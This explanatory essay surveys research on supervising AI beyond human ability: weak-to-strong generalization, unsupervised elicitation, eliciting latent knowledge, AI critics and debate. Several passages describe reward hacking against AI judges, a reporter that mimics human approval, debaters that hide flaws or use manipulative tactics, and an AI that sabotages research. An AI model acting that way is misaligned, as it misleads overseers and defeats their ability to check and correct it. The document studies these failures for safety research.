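A chess experiment shows how a model can outperform everyone in its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of Lichess games, without showing them the board or the rules. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third.

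Such a model gives each possible next move a probability. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses among the moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it assigned. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Near a temperature of 0, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above those of any player they had learned from. The third did not clearly exceed 1500. In the researchers' theory, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't do better than the best player, because its average result is the average of the players' results.

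Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest split evenly among six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. Near 0, it plays that move every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%. The low temperature works like a vote among the players. If 60% of them had made the same blunder, the model would make it every time.

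Lowering the temperature raised the first model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, and in some the improvement was more than five percentage points.

The third model's failure fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group capped at 1500. They suggest a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They did not test this by changing the variety of moves while keeping the players' strength the same.

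The same mechanism can combine different people's expertise. Suppose a pharmacist always judges medical answers correctly and guesses about code, while a programmer does the reverse. Each is right 75% of the time on an even mixture of questions. For every question, the correct verdict gets 75% of their votes on average, so a model that always gives the most probable verdict scores 100%. This wouldn't work if the programmer shared a popular misconception about medicine instead of guessing.

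Zhang and colleagues say their experiment shows only the removal of errors, and is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. The experiment therefore does not affect the argument about shared error. To overcome an error that its raters share, a model needs some source of information other than those raters.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Pretraining could be that source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human rater:

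1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making mistakes, and they trained a larger model on those labels. This was the strong student.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score).

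A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the faulty labels worked as well as correct ones. In one of their image experiments, the supervisor classified 56.6% of the images correctly, the student 60.7%, and the model trained on correct labels 63.7%. The student recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, or about 58% of the gap. A stronger student scored higher, at 64.2%, but recovered only about 42% of its gap, because it could have reached 74.9% with correct labels.

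The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each a little larger than its supervisor |
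| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method gave the largest improvement. Suppose the supervisor labels a claim false but the student puts a 90% probability on its being true. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "false". The confidence method adds a term that pushes it towards its own confident answer. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help everywhere, and it slightly hurt smaller students, whose confidence was presumably less reliable.

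The third task is the closest to RLHF, but it had the weakest results and is the least informative about the specification gap, because its "correct" labels were human preferences. Even a student that predicted people's choices as well as a model trained directly on them would reproduce whatever errors those people shared. Showing that a student can get past its supervisor's mistakes requires tasks whose correct answers are established independently.

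### Which mistakes a student copies

Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited labels and ordinary training should imitate its supervisor perfectly, and so recover none of the gap. The student outperforms its supervisor because training stops before the imitation becomes perfect.

They saw signs of this during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even though it had seen each example only once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But the researchers found that moment by checking against correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for work that nobody can judge. A developer who collected more labels of the same kind and trained on all of them could therefore make the student worse.

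The student copied some kinds of mistakes more than others. In one set of tests, the researchers kept the number of wrong labels constant and changed which labels were wrong. When the mistakes were random, students often continued to improve throughout training. When the wrong labels were on the longest examples, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real supervisor.

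Some simple geometry explains why. Suppose quality rises steadily with some feature of an answer, and the student can only draw straight lines. Two supervisors label the same four answers:

| Feature | True quality | Supervisor with uneven errors | Supervisor who always adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| 4 | 40 | 43 | 43 |

Every label is off by 3 points, so both supervisors have a mean squared error of 9. The straight line that best fits the uneven labels passes through the true scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, so that student makes no errors. The line that best fits the other labels passes through all four of them, so that student is wrong by 3 points every time.

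For squared error, the general result is

supervisor's error ≥ student's error + disagreement between them.

The result holds when the set of functions available to the student contains the true function and every weighted average of any two functions in the set, and when the student finds the best fit to the labels. In the first case the disagreement is 9, so the student can have no error. In the second it is zero, so the result doesn't guarantee any improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to a measure of the difference between probability distributions.

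A student that disagrees with its supervisor may just be making new mistakes. In this result, the student improves because it can represent the truth but not the supervisor's errors. A large language model can represent almost any pattern of errors, so in practice developers have to train it in a way that keeps it from learning the supervisor's. The same paper warns against training for too long, and finds that the supervisor still has to be fairly accurate and good at estimating its own uncertainty.

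*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how a student model could avoid learning some of its supervisor's errors. It studies simplified neural networks whose training is stopped early. By then, the student has learned the parts of the supervisor's labels that are about as simple as the true answer, and the more complicated parts have barely affected it. This helps if the supervisor's errors are more complicated than the truth. But a preference for longer answers is simpler than most truths about medicine, so early stopping might preserve that error and keep the student from learning some medical facts.

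Other papers look at how the student contributes to the gain. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the gain as drawing out features that the stronger model already has, which is the mechanism the objection depends on. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student needs any advantage by studying one with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. It then gives the student more features and finds that the number of features and the number of teacher-labelled examples both matter.

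Developers can also try to remove bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a second model to predict which of a supervisor model's labels are correct, based on the supervisor's internal activity. A student model trains only on the trusted labels, then supervises a larger model. Repeating this gave better results than having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly. *DC-W2S* (2026) similarly selects reliable labels to train models that check each step of reasoning in biology. These methods would be harder to use with human raters. Developers can't read a rater's internal activity, and a model that predicts correctness still needs some source from which to learn what a correct label looks like.

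The number of wrong labels can be a poor guide to what a student model will learn. He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, trained a small model on worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Even when 90% of the solutions reached the wrong answer, the model did better on hard tests than one trained on entirely correct solutions to easier parts of the same problems. The seriousness of the mistakes mattered more than the number of wrong answers. When two supervisors were wrong about 90% of the time, the student trained by the one that made more faulty steps scored 12 points lower on a standard test.

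A solution with one slip near the end still teaches mostly sound methods. A rating contains no solution steps, so a model can learn less from a wrong preference between two answers. In their main comparison, He and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the student, to generate the wrong solutions to hard problems, so their result is not strong evidence about learning from a weaker supervisor. Still, it supports the idea in the title of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), which proposes choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

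### Training without anyone's labels

If a model already has the right concept, a developer might not need labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples itself, and a search procedure looks for the labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

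score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. The second term prevents contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Without this term, the search sometimes gives every example the same label, which is very predictable but useless.

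Suppose the examples include the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests". Labeling both true gives a higher score than labeling one true and the other false, because under the model's concept of harmlessness each true label makes the other more likely. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds others one at a time and can change earlier ones.

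The researchers then trained models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels from an answer key or from people:

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | Answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | Answer key | 80.5% | 79.7% |
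| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | One person's choice per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

In the last row, ICM scored higher than individual human labels, but the test counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of four people. ICM was therefore better at predicting what a group would say. It could have done this just by removing random error, and the comparison does not measure errors that the group shared.

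The blog posts are better evidence because the bloggers reported their own gender. People identified the man's post 60% of the time in a sample of the test, while ICM reached about 80%. When the researchers instead gave the model examples labelled by people, it did not reach its full ability. Those labels were only 53.8% accurate, so they gave the model very little information about which post was the man's, whether or not the labellers shared a particular bias.

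Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model's concept of a good poem would suggest a preference for the sun. People therefore still have to say what they want, at least when it isn't a concept that stands out in the model. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles for a model to follow, use ICM to decide which answers follow them, and then check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

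In a larger test, they used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet against it. On average, this version scored about as well as one trained with the company's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the test is good evidence that developers can do without many of their human labels, but weaker evidence that the new assistant avoided human errors. If the scoring model had learned to reward flattery, a flattering assistant would have scored well.

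### Two models that fit the same labels

Coherence can't guarantee that a model is reporting the truth, because human beliefs are fairly coherent too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives the most detailed account of this problem.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions might remove the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. People watching the video would think the diamond was safe. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the picture and the missing diamond somewhere in its internal activity.

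The developers train a second part, the reporter, to read that activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the correct answers for training. Two very different reporters could result:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say.

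If people answer every training question correctly, the two reporters fit the labels equally well. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases where the developers need the reporter. A reward model for medical advice could similarly learn either to report whether an answer is accurate or to predict whether a layperson would approve of it.

If people make mistakes, the simulator fits their labels better than the translator does. Suppose they answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 30 wrong. The translator matches 970 of their answers, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, the translator would disagree with 300 labels, and the simulator would still match every one.

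If the training method assumes that one label in ten is a random mistake, each label that people get wrong is nine times as probable under the simulator as under the translator. Labels they get right don't favour either. Even if the developers began with odds of a million to one in favour of the translator, seven mistaken labels would reverse them. At a 3% error rate, about 230 labels would contain that many mistakes.

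As a precaution, developers could ask only questions that people can answer with confidence. This removes the evidence that favors the simulator, but both reporters then fit the answers equally well, and more questions of the same kind can't distinguish them. The same failure of identifiability occurs with the biased raters in the two worlds of Gaikwad's model. Which reporter the developers get depends on which is easier to learn in training.

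Harder questions with reliable labels would help somewhat. A person could secretly plan a way to tamper with the camera and then label the result correctly, even though other people would miss the trick. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would fail on this example, but one that simulated a very careful viewer, who checked for every trick a person could think of, would pass. The careful simulator would still miss a trick that depended on physics no person understood. Christiano and colleagues also consider labels from people with AI assistance and find a similar counterexample. With better labels, a reporter has to simulate a more capable person, but it can still fit the labels by doing so.

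Because the labels can't settle the matter, Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make training favour the translator. They propose penalties on features that a simulator would be likely to have, and then try to defeat each one:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of how people reason | If the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be even more complex |
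| Computing time | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | In a very large predictor, finding the relevant information could take longer than simulating a person |
| Waiting for the final video | The predictor may work out that the diamond is gone before it works out what people will see | If a thief disables the camera first, the predictor can tell what people will believe before it works out whether the theft succeeds |
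| Inconsistent answers | A simulator might report obvious tampering but deny it in a nearly identical case where people would miss it | A reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to the people checking |

After the report, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that all fit the video.

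These counterexamples show that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The researchers reject a training strategy if there is any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable AI becomes. They acknowledge that a model trained on easy questions might simply generalise to honest answers. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

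### Are people's mistakes easier to copy?

The experiments with small supervisors are encouraging partly because the students were bad at copying their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though every student was learning to match the labels. A large language model has little reason to already have a concept of what a much smaller model would get wrong. But it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may well have a concept of what a person would say.

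Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency and tested an extreme version of it. They added the supervisor's verdict to every question, as a remark that someone thought the answer was correct or incorrect. The student could then match the labels just by repeating the remark. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence method. The student still had its knowledge of the tasks, but training no longer got it to use that knowledge.

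Nobody tells a reward model how the rater will vote, so learning from people should be harder to fake than this, though how much harder depends on the mistake. Reward models have learned to favour agreement with the user without any such hint, and the larger ones that Shapira and colleagues tested were no less prone to this bias. Wen and colleagues found that labels from GPT-4o, which was extensively trained on human feedback, worked no better than individual people's labels for choosing helpful and harmless answers (65.2% against 65.5%). They suggest that GPT-4o's human training data may have limited its judgement.

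On the other hand, models can learn the truth from sources their raters haven't read. ICM's success with common misconceptions is an example. The false answers in that test are things people often say, so labels based on popular belief might have been fairly coherent, but the search still found labels almost as useful as the correct ones. However, people have already identified and corrected these mistakes in writing, and the model may have read those corrections, or even the benchmark itself.

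Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern, which they call pretraining leakage, about their own results. Their language models had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks, so the right concepts may have been unusually easy to draw out. The image experiment partly answers this, because the student models had never seen labels for any classification task and still recovered roughly half the gap. But their supervisor was another model, so the result tells us little about human mistakes. The researchers suggest checking whether the results hold when children aged about eight supervise the strongest models. Questions that most of the children get wrong in the same way would be the most informative.

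Even a student that judges better than its raters may not be a safe source of reward. Burns and colleagues measured how often their students answered a fixed set of questions correctly, but did not train another AI to earn high scores from those students. A reward model that recovers 80% of the gap still makes some mistakes that a model trained on correct labels would avoid, and training an AI to earn high scores from it could amplify those mistakes.

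## Can AI assistance let raters judge work beyond their own ability?

A developer can keep people as the judges and give them AI help, instead of training a model to judge in their place. For example, an assistant could point out the dangerous drug interaction in the long, warm answer about warfarin, and the rater could look it up and change their verdict. Researchers call methods like this scalable oversight, and they aim to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. The developer may not need more ratings, because the help changes what each rater can judge.

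### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods rely on work being easier to check than to produce, which is true of some arithmetic problems but not others. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. If the task is instead to give any number that is the product of exactly two primes, the producer only has to multiply 83 by 97, while a checker who sees only 8,051 has to find its factors. Checking would be easy again if the producer also gave the factors.

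In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes about 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The committees could also agree about a paper and both be wrong.

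Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Deliberate flaws may also be much harder to find than accidental ones. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

John Wentworth disputed that checking work is generally easier than producing it. He pointed out that writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Paul Christiano replied that the person checking can reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answered that a producer who wants to fool the checker will look for programs whose behaviour seems obvious but isn't.

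Christiano's better reply applied the premise a second time. He argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw but usually easy to confirm one that someone else has found, and that AI systems can find the flaws. Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that we would mostly fail to notice any flaws that are hard to confirm even when someone points them out, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

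Christiano's reply is a good reason to expect AI assistance to help, but it covers only the flaws an assistant reports. When the assistant reports none, the rater can't tell whether the work is sound or the assistant missed a flaw.

### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest form of assistance is a model that writes a critique for the rater to read. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 with summaries, the task on which evaluators with unlimited time had missed more than half of the critical errors. According to Leike, the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws, though this doesn't tell us how many they still missed. The task wasn't hard for people, and Leike suggests that the labellers may not have been very careful, so the critiques may have made up for a lack of attention more than a lack of ability.

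The researchers also tested whether the model failed to mention flaws it could detect, by comparing how well it identified flawed answers with how well it described the flaws. Leike found the difference surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, which gave the researchers known mistakes for training and testing. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms than it did.

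False alarms matter because the rater has to decide which criticisms to believe. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious flaw, and raters working alone catch 8 of them. A critic correctly describes the flaw in 16 of the flawed answers and invents one in 16 of the 80 sound answers. If raters rely entirely on the critic, the results depend on how well they judge its criticisms:

| How raters decide | Flawed answers caught (of 20) | Sound answers rejected (of 80) |
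|---|---|---|
| Alone, without a critic | 8 | 0 |
| By believing every criticism | 16 | 16 |
| By judging criticisms with 90% accuracy | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| By judging criticisms no better than a coin toss | 8 | 8 |

The critic greatly helps raters who can tell real flaws from invented ones, but it worsens the judgments of raters who can't. The warfarin rater can do this, because a claim about two named drugs is easy to look up. Raters who rely on the critic will still miss at least four flawed answers, however well they judge its criticisms, because it never mentions the flaws in those answers. A second critic would help only if it noticed flaws that the first one missed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence when the systems have the same blind spots. Their paper presents an economic model and doesn't measure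 how often this happens.

The critic can also learn the raters' errors. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, so people's ratings of critiques shaped what it wrote. If raters favour confident criticisms, training will make the critic write more of them, even if they are wrong.

### Debate before a human judge

A critic's mistakes would do less harm if another AI had a reason to expose them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such an arrangement in *AI safety via debate* (2018):

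1. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the AIs learn that honest answers win.

Debate between two AIs could let a judge answer questions they couldn't work out alone. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. The answer depends on every reply Black could make, every answer to each reply, and so on. With ten possible moves a turn and 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ ways to play. In the debate, one AI chooses White's moves, the other chooses Black's, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins this one game exactly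 when White could have forced a win, so the judge can answer the question without understanding why each move was good.

Irving and colleagues made the comparison precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They modeled the judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI supplies a proof, the judge can settle questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs, a class called NP. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that with two debaters playing optimally, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, computer scientists believe, much more.

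This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never misjudges the final position. The second assumption matters a lot because the judge sees so little of the whole argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate the judge must inspect and finds that even complex questions need very few human judgements. This saves the judge time, but a mistake in one of those few judgements can decide the outcome.

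### Do people judge better after a debate?

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would also be right only half the time, so a more convincing adviser can make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate.

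In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where skilled human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. When judges instead questioned a single adviser, 52% of their mistakes involved failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest one. In a debate, the opponent solves this problem by quoting the evidence.

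The mistakes that remained in debates had other causes, and a single mistake could have several. In 46% of them, the honest debater could have made better use of the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used AI debaters, also attributes most mistaken verdicts to the honest side's performance, especially its choice of quotations. More capable debaters should reduce such mistakes. But in 29% of the mistakes in the 2023 debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and a more capable dishonest debater may do this better.

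Later experiments tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments. The table gives judges' accuracy before and after each kind of help:

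| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Scientific and technological developments | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the second experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

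Final accuracy was modest, although the gain from debate looks large. Of the 92 judges, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed again would be right about half the time, so more than half of the rise could come from guessing. Guessing would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. Moving people from a false belief to a random guess is still an improvement, but their judgments would be a poor training signal.

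Two simple measures improved the verdicts. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from several of their experiments and kept only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, though this left only 27.6% of the verdicts. When they combined judges' votes, weighted by confidence, the accuracy of group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them, and discussion among the judges did not improve it further.

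Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge had chosen the wrong side. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of these failures. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not recognise it.

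### When the AI is far ahead of the judge

Raters will need assistance most when an AI is much more capable than they are. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. It measures ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%. The four games were debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate gave the highest success rate at a given Elo gap, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

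These rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each contest more even, but a failure at any step can make the whole process fail. If each step succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, all five steps in a five-step process would succeed 59% of the time.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate, rather than becoming steadily less effective as the gap grows. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, while a very weak judge may be unable to follow the argument. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

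A capable AI can also be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policies. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted views by an average of 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

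Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to about 51 words per message, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A developer might therefore protect raters by limiting how much an AI can write, though this would also leave an honest AI less room to explain complicated points.

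The policies had no correct answers, so the study didn't measure whether persuasion made people's judgements worse. Its findings are most relevant to raters who hear from only one AI. In a debate, both sides are equally persuasive, and the question is whether the honest side has an advantage.

Training results with AI judges are encouraging on this point, but mixed. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares ordinary training on an AI judge's scores with training through debate, using mathematics problems with known answers. With ordinary training, the AI learned to raise its scores by exploiting the judge, and debate reduced this. In another 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Neither experiment tested how human judges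 would fare.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even when the judge is perfect. Suppose an AI called Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob, the opposing AI, has good reason to think the claim is false, but neither debater can find the bad step. If Bob has to name the bad step, he has only a one in 1,000 chance of picking it, so Alice will almost certainly win. If the judge instead rejects every argument whose steps nobody can fully check, sound arguments of the same length will lose too.

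Beth Barnes and Christiano identified this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. The board-game analogy leaves it out by assuming a perfect player, who always finds the refutation if there is one. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a flaw can be easier to hide than to find. Wentworth's objection therefore also applies to the AI that is supposed to do the checking.

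Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change Bob's task in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of naming a flaw. Alice can then dispute one of the probabilities, and the debate moves to that smaller claim.

Bob could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.5% probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so Bob can reject the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. Alice gains almost nothing by disputing any single step, because 99.5% is close to a fair estimate for each.

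But Bob could also reject a sound argument of 1,000 steps this way, because each estimate would be only half a point too low. The method therefore has to assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the verdict on the main one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's. When the assumption fails, the method returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

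*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Its guarantee covers each question, whereas the earlier method's guarantee holds on average over many questions. Bob can either win the debate by showing that Alice's argument depends too delicately on its parts, or choose one part to examine.

In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 26% chance of finding a mistake by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check them all. Bob can then win by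 objecting that the argument is too delicate.

Debate saves a lot of work when each paper raises further questions. With 99 parts at each of five levels, a complete check would cover about 9.5 billion final claims. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false part at every level, about 3,000 debates would be enough to expose a false claim 95% of the time.

However, Li and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle that answers any question a debater asks, so the guarantee depends on those answers being correct. Suppose 40 of the 99 papers really support the claim, but judges share a weakness for confident statistics and would wrongly approve another 26. Alice can then say that 66 papers support the claim, and the judges will approve any of them that Bob picks. More debates would repeat the judges' mistake, just as more ratings do in ordinary RLHF.

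### How reliable are the judgements that remain?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. It describes a hypothetical AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the AI through debate until it is honest in all but a small fraction of cases, then continue that training while the AI works. The plan is limited to settings where a few mistakes could not cause a disaster.

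The debate plan assumes that human judges' random errors will average out over training. It also assumes that their systematic error will stay below some limit, though it doesn't have to be zero. Because people can't judge every debate, the plan uses a model to imitate the human judges, and that model's systematic error must stay below a limit too.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges against known answers in fields such as mathematics, and checking for known biases in other fields. They acknowledge that success in mathematics may not carry over, that people may have biases nobody has discovered, and that no one yet knows how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the plan. To make it easier, they restrict the AI to technical questions on which they expect people to be less biased, and suggest barring debaters from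 making the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge.

A recent experiment suggests that such biases persist even when a debater has an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, unnecessary jargon, fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for either side, so an honest debater could use them too, but the outcome would then depend partly on who used them better.

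The study doesn't show that such tactics would arise in training, because it instructed the AIs to use them. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the tactics may have weaker effects in typical debates. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect.

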